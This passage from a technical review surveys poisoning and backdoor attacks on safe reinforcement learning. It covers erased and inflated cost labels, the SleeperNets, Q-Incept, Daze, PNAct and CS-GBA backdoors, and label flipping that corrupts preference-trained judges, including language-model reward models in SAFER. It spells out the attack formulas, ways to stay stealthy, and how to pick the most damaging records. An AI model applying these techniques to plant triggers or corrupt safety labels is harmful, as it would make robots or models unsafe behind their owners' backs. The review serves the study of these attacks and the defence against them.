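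Now an attacker erases a fraction f of the contacts recorded on the short route. The recorded average becomes 5 + (35 − 40f)p, and the largest share within budget rises to

p = 20 / (35 − 40f)

The true average is still 5 + 35p.

| Short-route contacts erased | Trips by the short route | Average reward | Recorded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 8.7 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 65% | 8.9 | 25 | 27.6 |
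| 20% | 74% | 9.2 | 25 | 30.9 |
| 30% | 87% | 9.6 | 25 | 35.4 |
| 37.5% | 100% | 10 | 25 | 40 |

The recorded cost is the same in every row, so an engineer reading the training log would see a robot that meets its cost budget exactly and earns more reward than before. The true cost also rises faster as more contacts are erased. The first 10% of erased contacts adds 2.6 to it, and the last 7.5% adds 4.6.

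The multiplier λ is no better as a warning. With accurate labels, the two routes score equally when λ is 3/35, or about 0.086. When the attacker erases 20% of the contacts, the recorded cost first falls to 20.4, and λ falls too. The robot then takes the short route more often, which pushes the recorded cost above 25 and raises λ again. λ settles at 3/27, or about 0.111, where the routes score equally under the false labels. The poisoned run therefore ends with a slightly higher penalty per contact than the clean one. λ drops to zero and stays there only if the attacker erases more than 37.5% of the contacts, because the short route then appears to be within budget on every trip.

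With the same numbers, CPQ would instead give the short route no credit while its recorded cost is above the limit of 25. Erasing 20% of the contacts would therefore have no effect, but erasing 37.5% would bring the recorded cost within the limit, and the robot would take the short route every time.

### The attacks in the Safe-RULE study

The most detailed measurements come from Safe-RULE, a June 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues that is mainly about repairing poisoned policies. They attacked offline datasets for four simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach a goal, and in PointPush, it has to push a box to a goal. In CarCircle, a car drives in circles within boundaries. In AntVelocity, a four-legged body runs under a speed limit. The budget κ was 10.

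They trained CPQ, described above, and three other algorithms on each poisoned dataset. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag apply a Lagrangian penalty while staying close to the recorded behaviour. COptiDICE imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that fit the best long-run behaviour within the budget.

To produce harmful data, the attacker trains a separate policy in the simulator and records its behaviour. In the Max Cost attack, this policy learns to seek out hazards. In Max Reward, it learns to do the task while ignoring cost, which also leads it into hazards. In Min Reward, it learns to do the task badly. The attacker selects the most extreme recordings, sets all their costs to zero and mixes them into the clean data at a poisoning rate of 5% or 15%. The Max Cost and Max Reward recordings also get high reward labels. The paper is inconsistent about the reward labels for Min Reward,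 which are high in the main text but low in the appendix.

The table shows the true cost per episode, before any repair, of policies trained with 5% and 15% of the data poisoned. A cost above 10 exceeds the budget.

| Attack | Algorithm | PointGoal | CarCircle | AntVelocity | PointPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Cost | BCQ-Lag | 31.1 / 69.0 | 88.8 / 136.2 | 50.8 / 74.2 | 35.7 / 14.5 |
| Max Cost | BEAR-Lag | 208.0 / 262.1 | 64.6 / 94.1 | 101.3 / 520.3 | 31.5 / 95.6 |
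| Max Cost | CPQ | 42.1 / 42.1 | 52.4 / 195.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
| Max Cost | COptiDICE | 64.3 / 45.3 | 94.1 / 90.7 | 108.0 / 39.8 | 31.5 / 37.7 |
| Max Reward | BCQ-Lag | 30.6 / 32.6 | 64.9 / 83.9 | 89.0 / 94.8 | 40.5 / 27.8 |
| Max Reward | BEAR-Lag | 69.8 / 30.8 | 56.2 / 58.9 | 60.5 / 0.1 | 13.4 / 11.8 |
| Max Reward | CPQ | 32.0 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 11.4 |
| Max Reward | COptiDICE | 60.6 / 70.3 | 75.2 / 97.2 | 90.2 / 46.1 | 28.7 / 53.0 |
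| Min Reward | BCQ-Lag | 33.6 / 18.9 | 62.5 / 27.1 | 123.9 / 5.1 | 82.8 / 38.9 |
| Min Reward | BEAR-Lag | 27.9 / 6.8 | 79.1 / 68.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.7 / 28.5 |
| Min Reward | CPQ | 52.9 / 54.6 | 134.8 / 73.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| Min Reward | COptiDICE | 46.4 / 36.6 | 69.3 / 84.4 | 140.2 / 43.9 | 45.3 / 34.4 |

Cost exceeded the budget in 77 of the 96 combinations. In some of those 77, the robot also did its task well, which is what a cost poisoner would want. With 5% poisoned data, the AntVelocity policies trained with BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE earned rewards between 2,782 and 3,019, while their costs were 5 to 14 times the budget.

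Other policies were both dangerous and useless. Under Max Cost at 5%, BEAR-Lag's PointGoal robot had a cost of 208 and a reward of 0.0. CPQ often failed at the task instead of becoming unsafe. All six of its AntVelocity policies had zero cost and a reward near −3,000. Of the 19 combinations that stayed within budget, 15 had a negative reward, so a low cost usually meant that the robot wasn't doing its task. CPQ in CarCircle under Max Reward was an exception, with zero cost and rewards of 285 and 365.

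A higher poisoning rate did not reliably do more harm. Tripling it raised the cost in 21 of the 48 comparisons, lowered it in 21 and left it unchanged in 6.

The attacks' contribution to the danger is harder to determine. Jiang and colleagues compare the poisoned policies with clean ones trained from scratch, but they show the clean policies' costs only as chart bars without values. They also say they trained the clean policies for ten times as many steps, so longer training may explain part of any difference.

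Even without an attack, BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ often exceeded the cost limit in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which supplied the datasets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports results for AntVelocity on clean data, using the benchmark's scale, where the cost limit is 1. BCQ-Lag's cost was 4.15 and COptiDICE's was 3.28, so both ran too fast before any poisoning. CPQ had zero cost and a normalised reward of −1.01, which suggests that its failure in this task comes from the algorithm rather than the poison.

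The study also does not isolate the effect of false labels. The Max Cost and Max Reward attacks add dangerous behaviour to the dataset, raise its recorded reward and erase its cost at the same time. Since BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag stay close to recorded behaviour, the extra recordings might have harmed them even with accurate labels. In the Min Reward attack, the attacker did not choose recordings because they were dangerous, yet the cost exceeded the budget in 24 of 32 combinations. Jiang and colleagues attribute unsafe policies mainly to underestimated cost, which fits the causal chain, but their tables cover only the policies' behaviour and leave out the critics' estimates.

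### Studies that change only the labels

A direct test would erase selected cost labels from a dataset, leave the trajectories and rewards unchanged, and compare the true violations of a policy trained on the altered data with those of a policy trained on the original labels. No published study appears to have done this and reported numerical results for the violations.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) and *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) both study falsified costs, but they belong to the literature on reward poisoning. In these papers, "cost" means the single number that the learner tries to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. *PNAct* (2025) does target safety constraints, but it uses a backdoor. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues argue that poisoned trajectories could teach a world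 model that a hazardous lane change has a low cost, but they don't measure this effect.

The closest experiment is by Gelo and colleagues, who flipped the safety labels of a random 20% of the trajectories in their highway simulator and left the rewards untouched. Unsafe trajectories lost their violation mark, and safe ones gained a false mark at a random step. The policies' task scores stayed stable. Violation rates changed less with the method that spreads each mark back over earlier steps than with the two comparison methods, one of which used the single marks directly and the other a classifier of dangerous steps.

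This is the best direct evidence that false safety labels can change how dangerously a vehicle drives without changing its task score. The evidence is still limited, because the violation rates appear in a chart without values and each setting had only three training runs. Gelo and colleagues call these labels adversarial, but they picked the trajectories at random, which a real adversary would have no reason to do.

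They also moved the violation mark in unsafe trajectories by up to 15 steps in either direction, which left each trajectory's total cost unchanged. They prove that moving cost within a trajectory doesn't change the best policy. But in practice the critic has to learn from the individual steps, and the two comparison methods were again more sensitive to the error. An audit that checked only each episode's total cost would miss this kind of change.

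### Inflated costs

An attacker can also add violations that never happened. If the attacker adds b false contacts to every trip, the constraint becomes J_c + b ≤ κ, or J_c ≤ κ − b, which tightens the budget without changing κ. In the two-route example, 10 false contacts per trip cut the share of short trips from 57% to 29%, and 20 cut it to zero. Beyond 20, even the detour exceeds the budget, and λ rises without limit.

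The robot's response then depends on its other options. If it has to travel, it keeps taking the detour, which still has the lower recorded cost. If it can stay at its dock for no reward and no cost, it starts to skip trips. With 45 false contacts per trip, the detour's recorded cost is 50, and the robot travels only half the time.

Inflated costs can also make a robot more dangerous if the attacker assigns them to safe behaviour. Suppose the attacker adds more than 35 false contacts to each detour and none to the short route. The short route then has both the higher reward and the lower recorded cost, so a robot that has to travel takes it every time.

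No published experiment seems to have tested inflated safety costs as an attack. But inflating costs uniformly has the same effect as lowering the budget κ, so experiments with tight budgets show the likely result. Under a restrictive budget, Gelo and colleagues' simulated car kept a large distance from other vehicles and left the highway. Their simulated arm avoided the hazard region but did not reach its target.

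The effect of inflated costs also depends on the algorithm. *AutoCost* (2023) set the cost limit below zero in simulated tasks, which no policy can satisfy when costs are never negative. With a limit of −1.0, constrained policy optimization (CPO) had no violations but performed significantly worse. Another algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, behaved much as it did with a limit of zero. The same cost inflation could therefore disable one robot and barely change another that already has a very strict budget.

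An overcautious robot is easier to notice than a dangerous one because it visibly fails at its job, but its owners may create a danger when they try to fix it. If the robot has 20 false contacts per trip, they can restore the old behaviour by raising the budget κ from 25 to 45. If they later retrain the robot on accurate labels but keep the budget at 45, it can take the short route on every trip.

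### Accidental and deliberate errors

Cost labels contain mistakes even when everyone involved is honest. An annotator may overlook a contact, or a sensor may register one that didn't happen. Deliberate errors differ mainly in that an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) models an adversary who sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed total number of flips. The learner gets only one label for each trajectory, so it cannot average out errors across repeated labels.

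The two-route example shows why that choice matters. Suppose each trip has 100 steps and an annotator mislabels 10% of them at random. The expected recorded cost of a trip with c true contacts is then

0.9c + 0.1(100 − c) = 10 + 0.8c

The short route's recorded cost rises only from 40 to 42, but the detour's rises from 5 to 14, because the detour has more safe steps for the annotator to mislabel. The robot therefore takes the short route less often, on 39% of trips, and its true cost is 18.8. An attacker who changes the same number of labels per short trip (ten), but only to erase contacts, raises the share to 80% and the true cost to 33.

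Random errors make the robot more cautious here because hazards are rare on both routes. If most steps were hazardous, random errors would erase more contacts than they added.

Experiments with random label errors have produced both cautious and dangerous behaviour. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) trained a model to infer costs from labels that only accept or reject a stretch of recorded behaviour. They then made a growing share of those labels wrong in four simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25.

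| Task | Cost at 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% wrong labels | Reward at 0% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3, 15.9, 24.4, 17.2 | 2,522 and 2,346 |
| Hopper | 18.0, 33.9, 27.3, 49.0 | 1,426 and 1,310 |
| AntRun | 23.0, 21.0, 18.8, 25.8 | 494 and 310 |
| CarRun | 21.4, 17.8, 11.7, 27.4 | 566 and 457 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, reward was lower in all four tasks, by 37% in AntRun. Low and colleagues attribute this to the method becoming more conservative when it is uncertain. They also say that costs stayed near or below the limit with up to 10% of the labels wrong, but Hopper's cost was already about a third over the limit with only 5% wrong. At 20%, three of the four tasks were over the limit. The results varied a lot between training runs (the standard deviation for Hopper at 20% was 55), so the size of the increase in cost is uncertain.

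In a simulated navigation task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), mislabelling 5% of the preferences increased the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 16.8 to 24.5. Errors did less damage in a driving task, which the paper attributes to clear safety boundaries such as lane lines and minimum distances. A distorted cost estimate alone doesn't show how many more violations the policy will commit.

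The label errors in these results were random, so an attacker who chose which labels to change might do more damage with the same number of changes. Work on ordinary offline learning suggests that targeting matters a great deal. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that poisoning 1% of a dataset, targeting rare patterns of behaviour, reduced performance by 90%. Research on safe learning often deliberately excludes label errors. For example, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) takes its labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that labelling mistakes don't affect its test of the algorithm.

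Mathematical guarantees against deliberate errors in costs are also less developed than those for rewards. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that several earlier guarantees for learning from corrupted feedback limit the loss of reward but do not address constraint violations. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) gives limits on violations for a learner that receives an estimate of the total corruption in advance. It extends these limits to estimates that are too low or too high, and calls this a first step. A robot developer could base such an estimate on an annotator's usual error rate, but an attacker has no reason to stay within that rate.

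## Unsafe behaviour that appears only on a trigger

A robot trained on false cost labels can be dangerous on any trip, so a few trials with a trustworthy contact counter will probably expose it. A backdoored robot passes those trials because it stays within its budget until it encounters the trigger.

The delivery robot in the two-route example makes 5 contacts on the detour and 40 on the short route, with a budget of 25. If it takes the short route only when a certain sign hangs in the room, and the detour otherwise, it will average 5 contacts per trip in a test without the sign. Even if the sign appears on one trip in a hundred, the average rises only to 5.35, still far below the budget. Longer testing helps only if the trigger appears during the test. A trigger that appears by chance on one trip in a thousand has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 test trips, and an attacker can choose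 one that never appears by chance.

Adapters and vision-language-action models can carry backdoors too, but the attacks below target policies that learn by reinforcement.

### Planting a backdoor through rewards

TrojDRL, an attack from 2019, added a trigger to some of the situations a learner saw in training. It recorded a reward of +1 if the learner took the attacker's target action there and −1 if it did anything else. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that for any fixed reward of this kind, the attack fails on some tasks.

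As an invented example, suppose the target action for the mug robot is the direct reach through the glasses. Let V(s′) be the discounted reward that the current policy would go on to collect from the next situation, s′. V is 2 after the direct reach and 8 after the careful approach, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. TrojDRL gives the direct reach a reward of 1 and the careful approach a reward of −1, so the direct reach is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the careful approach is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Because the careful approach is still worth more, the robot stays careful even with the trigger in view.

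A bonus and penalty larger than 2.7 would reverse the order here, but another situation might need 27. Large bonuses also disrupt the robot's normal behaviour. In one counterexample in *SleeperNets*, a slow path to the goal becomes better than a fast one because the learner collects bonuses along the way.

SleeperNets replaces the fixed bonus with a reward that cancels whatever comes later. In a situation with the trigger, the attacker records

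r′ = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r′ = −γV(s′) for any other action

When the learner computes an action's long-run value, it adds γV(s′) back to the recorded reward, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. In the example, the recorded reward is −0.8 for the direct reach and −7.2 for the careful approach. The learner therefore values the direct reach 1 higher than the careful approach, however badly the reach ends.

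The false reward therefore has to follow the current policy's value estimates, V. V rises as the robot gets better at its task, so a correction computed earlier in training would no longer cancel it. The attacker can't read V directly, but can estimate it after an episode finishes by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each step, then edit the record before the learner trains on it.

These rewards secure attack success, meaning a high probability of the target action when the trigger is present. The attacker also wants normal behaviour to stay the same, so SleeperNets makes another correction to the reward one step before the trigger. This prevents the chance of meeting a trigger from making ordinary situations look better or worse. Rathbun and colleagues proved that under these rewards every policy keeps its true value in situations without the trigger. The best policy for the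 poisoned task is therefore also the best policy for the real one, except when the trigger appears. The proof concerns optimal policies, which a neural network may not reach.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six simulated tasks: merging onto a highway, steering a small robot car, a racing game, two Atari games and bitcoin trading. Attack success averaged 100% over three training runs in every task, and normal performance was at least 96.5% of a clean policy's. A version of TrojDRL that, like SleeperNets, doesn't alter the learner's actions had success rates between 57% and 99.8%. To measure success, the researchers inserted the trigger into every observation of a normal episode and calculated how likely the policy was to choose the target action. A score of 100% means that the policy chooses that action every time, but the score does not measure how often a crash follows.

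In highway merging, the SleeperNets attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 0.25% of training steps poisoned. The attacker could check progress during training and stop poisoning whenever the success rate was 100%. In bitcoin trading, this lowered the share of poisoned steps to 0.0006%, or six in a million. The attacker needs access to the machine on which the victim trains and the ability to change both observations and rewards.

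### Rewards that stay in range, and rewards nobody touches

The correction that makes SleeperNets work also makes it detectable, because −γV(s′) can be far larger in magnitude than any reward the task gives. In the Atari game Q*bert, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to +6. A range check would flag these, and many training programs already clip or rescale rewards.

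Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, reran the older attacks with false rewards confined to the natural range. The success rate of the SleeperNets attack fell to 1.5% in highway merging, even with 10% of the steps poisoned. It was 56% in Q*bert and 87% with the robot car, and stayed at 100% only in the Atari game Breakout. A false reward within the natural range can be too small to outweigh the later rewards from a good action. For example, if a good action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9, while a single false reward is worth at most 1.

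The researchers' own attack, Q-Incept, gets around the limit by falsifying what the learner did. The attacker finds steps where an action turned out well, adds the trigger to the recorded situation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then credits the target action with the original action's good result. Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven simulated tasks, 93% in a network-defence task and 62% in highway merging. The researchers suspect that the attack does worse on the highway task because the task's rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish other actions, and because an episode ends immediately after a crash. Task design may therefore offer some protection. A developer who separately logs the commands sent to the motors could also compare them with the actions in the training data.

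That comparison would not catch Daze, the attack through a compromised simulator in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, because Daze leaves the rewards accurate and instead changes which actions the simulator carries out. If the robot does not take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, usually with bad results. If the robot does take it, the simulator carries out the action the policy would have chosen without the trigger. The robot therefore learns to take the target action whenever the trigger appears, because that is the only way to keep control. The attack requires no knowledge of the task, as long as random actions work less well than deliberate ones, which is nearly always true in robotics.

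### From simulation to a physical robot

In the physical test of Daze, the wheeled robot accelerated into another robot at a crossing when the trigger appeared. Rathbun and colleagues call this the first transfer of such a backdoor from a simulator to real hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, published around the same time, compared four attacks, including its own, DGBA, on a TurtleBot3, another small wheeled robot. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, using the PPO and TRPO algorithms and a 5% poisoning rate, then placed a printed patch on the floor as the trigger.

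| Attack | Goal reached without trigger (PPO / TRPO) | Attack success (PPO / TRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / 93.4% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 87.9% | 21.3% / 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 82.5% | 34.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 88.2% | 57.0% / 46.5% |
| DGBA | 89.1% / 90.7% | 83.5% / 76.3% |

SleeperNets came last, despite perfect results in its original simulations. The paper attributes this to the robot's laser range finder, which also guides its steering and isn't affected by a patch on the floor. The policy therefore receives the patch together with laser readings that were never paired with it in training. DGBA trains on a range of patches instead of one, and its success with PPO fell to 43.4% when the researchers used a single fixed patch.

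DGBA may also outperform the other attacks because it has more access to the training process. The paper describes an attacker who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data, but its training procedure includes an extra objective that pushes the policy towards the attacker's action. An attacker who could only edit images could not add this objective. The tests covered only one kind of robot and one navigation task.

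### PNAct: breaking the cost budget on cue

The attacks above target a particular action and use reward to measure normal behaviour. Unlike them, *PNAct* (2025), short for "positive and negative action", measures whether a policy trained under a cost budget exceeds that budget. The attacker is a training provider or someone who uploads a finished policy for others to download.

The attacker first trains two reference policies, an unsafe one that optimises only for reward and a safe one that stays within the budget. The attacker then uses both to train a third policy, which the user receives. In ordinary situations, training moves this policy's actions towards those of the safe policy and away from those of the unsafe one. When the trigger is present, training does the opposite.

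The attacker in *PNAct* controls the training procedure and rewrites its objective, but the recorded rewards and costs stay accurate, so an audit of the cost labels would find nothing wrong. The attack is therefore not cost poisoning, and *PNAct* calls its method "non-poisoning".

The paper defines two tests, each of which a policy passes or fails. The backdoor is effective if

J_c(trigger) > J_c(no trigger) and J_c(trigger) > κ

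and it is stealthy if

J_r(trigger) ≥ J_r(no trigger) and J_c(no trigger) ≤ κ

An attack is effective if the trigger raises the cost and the resulting cost exceeds the budget. It is stealthy if the policy stays within budget without the trigger and loses no reward when the trigger appears. Unlike the definition in *SleeperNets*, this one does not compare the backdoored policy with a clean one.

The experiments used three simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium. Each had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The trigger was a particular arrangement of vases in the room, so the attacker would not have to interfere with the robot's sensors. About one training episode in n contained the trigger. The table covers the PointGoal task with n = 10. The safe reference policy was trained with RCPO, an algorithm that penalises cost much as the Lagrangian method does. The figures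 are averages over 100 episodes.

| Policy | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean RCPO | 19.12 ± 6.42 | 21.17 ± 6.23 | 26.19 ± 29.63 | 26.31 ± 23.39 |
| Backdoored | 15.86 ± 7.57 | 21.68 ± 4.29 | 22.57 ± 25.01 | 45.89 ± 31.96 |

The trigger doubled the backdoored policy's cost and raised its reward by more than a third, so an owner who counted only goals reached would think the robot was performing well. The same arrangement of vases barely changed the clean policy's cost, so the increase comes from the backdoored policy's training and not from a harder room.

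Without any attack, the clean policy was also over the limit while the backdoored one was under it, so a buyer who tested both would reject the clean policy and accept the backdoored one. Of the nine clean policies meant to be safe, four exceeded a cost of 25 without the trigger, the worst at 32.16, compared with one of the 45 backdoored policies. *PNAct* suggests that pushing the policy away from unsafe actions makes it somewhat more cautious. In PointGoal, the more cautious backdoored policy also earned 17% less reward than the clean one, which a buyer could notice only by training a clean policy for comparison.

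The costs vary widely between episodes. The paper calls the figures after the ± sign variances, but they are probably standard deviations. If so, the average of 22.57 has a standard error of about 2.5, and a repeat of the test could easily give an average above 25. The difference between the average costs with and without the trigger is about 23, more than five times its standard error, which is much harder to explain by chance. The costs vary far more in other settings. With a four-legged robot and n = 15, they were 19.8 ± 100.17 without the trigger and 49.7 ± 123.16 with it.

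Five of the 45 settings failed at least one test, all of them with n at 20 or 25.

- With the four-legged robot, three policies stayed under the limit even with the trigger, at costs of 22.07, 22.25 and 24.71.
- One PointGoal policy failed both tests: its cost hardly changed (20.03 to 20.86) and its reward fell.
- Another PointGoal policy cost 25.59 without the trigger, slightly over the limit.

When trigger episodes are rarer, the policy has fewer unsafe actions to imitate, so the backdoor weakens as n grows. The pass marks also don't show how narrow some results were. Three more settings passed the effectiveness test with triggered costs between 25 and 26, and a rerun would probably move some settings across the limit.

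### The access that other attacks need

*PNAct* credits *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) with the first backdoor in safe reinforcement learning. The attack targets training guided by signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that hold over time. For example, a formula might require a robot to always stay at least half a metre from a person. The formula also gives each run a score, which is 0.2 if the closest approach was 0.7 metres and −0.1 if it was 0.4 metres. A learner can train on these scores, so the step that computes them from the formula is a natural place to tamper.

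Like PNAct, this attack happens during training, so a training provider could carry it out, but someone who only supplies data probably could not. According to *PNAct*, the attacker must also write specifications for each scenario and connect a program that interprets them to the learner, an approach that becomes resource-intensive and unreliable in complex or random environments. *PNAct* proposes a rival attack, however, and its main results do not directly compare the two. Temporal logic is still used in the field. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autonomous driving.

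*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on offline learning that a data supplier could carry out. The attacker can read the whole dataset and change the situation, action and reward in up to 5% of its records, but does not interfere with the victim's training program. The attacker adds the trigger to each chosen record, replaces the action with a harmful one and gives it a high reward. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions unlike those in the data, so the harmful action has to stay close to recorded behaviour.

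The attack's effect depends heavily on which records the attacker changes. Zhao and colleagues trained their own value estimator on the clean data and chose the records where its predictions were most wrong, since these move a learner's estimates furthest. On data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the trigger cut the reward to 452, compared with 2,972 when the same number of records were chosen at random.

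Those tests attacked CQL, an algorithm that by design underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. The next table gives its reward in three simulated robots when the trigger appeared at regular intervals.

| Body | No trigger | Every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

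The trigger must appear often for the backdoor to work. When it appears at one step in ten, Hopper can hardly move, but at one step in fifty, Hopper performs almost normally. An attacker who can show the trigger only briefly would gain little in that case, although showing it for five consecutive steps cut Walker2d's reward to 1,973. Zhao and colleagues report single averages without a measure of spread, so it is hard to judge how stable these numbers are.

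The study describes CQL and the other algorithms it attacks as "safety-constrained", but their constraint keeps a learner close to its data. These algorithms have no cost budget or cost critic, and the study measures lost reward, not collisions or other violations. A robot that falls over on a trigger may well be dangerous, but PNAct's robot is a different problem because it does its task better while exceeding its cost budget. It is not known whether a supplier who edits 5% of a dataset could plant that kind of behaviour.

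Poisoning more data can expose the attack. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of altered records to 10%, Hopper's reward without any trigger fell from 1,941 to 937, a drop that an ordinary performance test would reveal.

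## When the judge that scores safety is itself corrupted

A robot's safety labels often come from a learned judge, such as a reward model, a cost model or a vision-language model that scores recordings of the robot. An attacker who corrupts the source of these labels doesn't have to edit the robot's dataset. Most such judges were trained on human labels, and errors in those labels can reappear in every score the judge later gives.

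### How a judge learns from comparisons

Annotators would struggle to decide whether a reach past some glasses deserves a cost of 0.6 or 0.8, but they can usually tell which of two reaches was safer. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, note that people can supply comparisons more easily than absolute scores. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

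P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the judge's scores for the two options. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and to 95% if it leads by 3. Training adjusts the judge until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. When annotators compare whole runs, r_A is the discounted sum of the rewards along run A. The annotators don't mark which steps made one run better, so the judge must infer this during training.

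The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to every score doesn't change the result. Comparisons can therefore rank two routes by safety, but they can't establish that either one is within a cost budget of κ. A team that wants to enforce a budget needs other labels to set the zero point, such as runs that an annotator accepts or rejects. An attacker could tamper with those labels too.

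### How many flipped labels it takes

Suppose annotators prefer the mug robot's careful route to the direct reach in 95% of comparisons. A judge fitted to these labels scores the careful route ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher. If an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random, the careful route wins only 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.21. The early flips reduce the gap most, with the first 10% cutting it to 1.82. At 50% the gap is zero, and beyond that the judge scores the direct reach higher.

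If these comparisons make up 2% of the dataset, flipping half of them changes 1% of all labels. An attacker who flips only labels that favour the careful route needs to change 0.9%, because flipping 45 of every 100 of these comparisons produces an even split.

The attacker may need far fewer flips. Suppose the robot's total score also includes a 2-point bonus for the quicker route, the direct reach. With a clean judge, the careful route's total is still 0.94 higher. Randomly flipping about 8% of these comparisons, or 0.15% of the dataset, is enough to bring the gap between the judge's safety scores for the two routes below 2, which gives the direct reach the higher total. The judge would still rank the careful route as safer, so a developer who checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong.

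In a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, 400 would concern the glasses, and flipping about 200 of them would cancel the judge's preference. If the judge then scores 5 million training steps and 2% of them are near glasses, those 200 flips lead to 100,000 misleading scores. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, though it would with a careless annotator, because the judge makes the same error each time.

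This arithmetic leaves out any interaction between the two routes. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so false labels about glasses may also affect its scores for vases, and correct labels about vases may partly repair its scores for glasses.

### Well-chosen flips in language models

The clearest measurements of targeted label flips come from language models without a body. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, taken from two safety datasets. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly each taught safety, flipped the labels of the top-ranked ones and trained new reward models on the altered data.

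They built the ranking with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. They looked for features that behaved differently in preferred and rejected answers, and kept 32 that the language model GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. A comparison ranked high if the preferred answer showed the safe features much more strongly than the rejected answer did, and the unsafe features less strongly.

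The table gives the smaller model's safety and chat scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing would earn about 50.

| Labels flipped | Random choice (safety / chat) | Choice by the judge's score gap | Choice by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.3 / 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 / 91.9 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 83.1 / 89.1 |
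| 1% | 91.9 / 89.9 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 79.7 / 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 / 88.3 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 78.1 / 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 71.8 / 91.3 |

Flipping the labels on 0.5% of the comparisons, about 510, lowered the judge's safety score by 9 points. Flipping another 4,600, for a total of 5%, lowered it by 11 more. The judge's chat score hardly changed, so a developer who tested only general quality would have accepted the judge. At the 5% rate, the larger model's safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1, while its chat score rose slightly.

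Even the worst of these judges picked the safer answer about 72% of the time, so the attack weakened its preference for safety without reversing it. This fits the arithmetic above, because all the comparisons came from safety datasets and the flipped 5% of labels were a small share of the evidence about safety. In a robot dataset where only 2% of comparisons concern a given hazard, the same number of flips could probably have a larger effect.

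Shi and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on their scores, so we don't know how much a chatbot's behaviour would have changed. The table also has no measure of spread. Random flips raised the safety score by almost a point in one case, which suggests that differences of that size are noise.

### Installing a target policy through preferences

An attacker who wants one particular behaviour must do more than weaken the judge, because the poisoned comparisons have to make the target policy come out best overall. Nika and colleagues studied how many false comparisons an attacker must add to achieve this against two kinds of learner. The first, the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a judge and then trains a policy on its scores. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate judge. It makes preferred actions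 more likely relative to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

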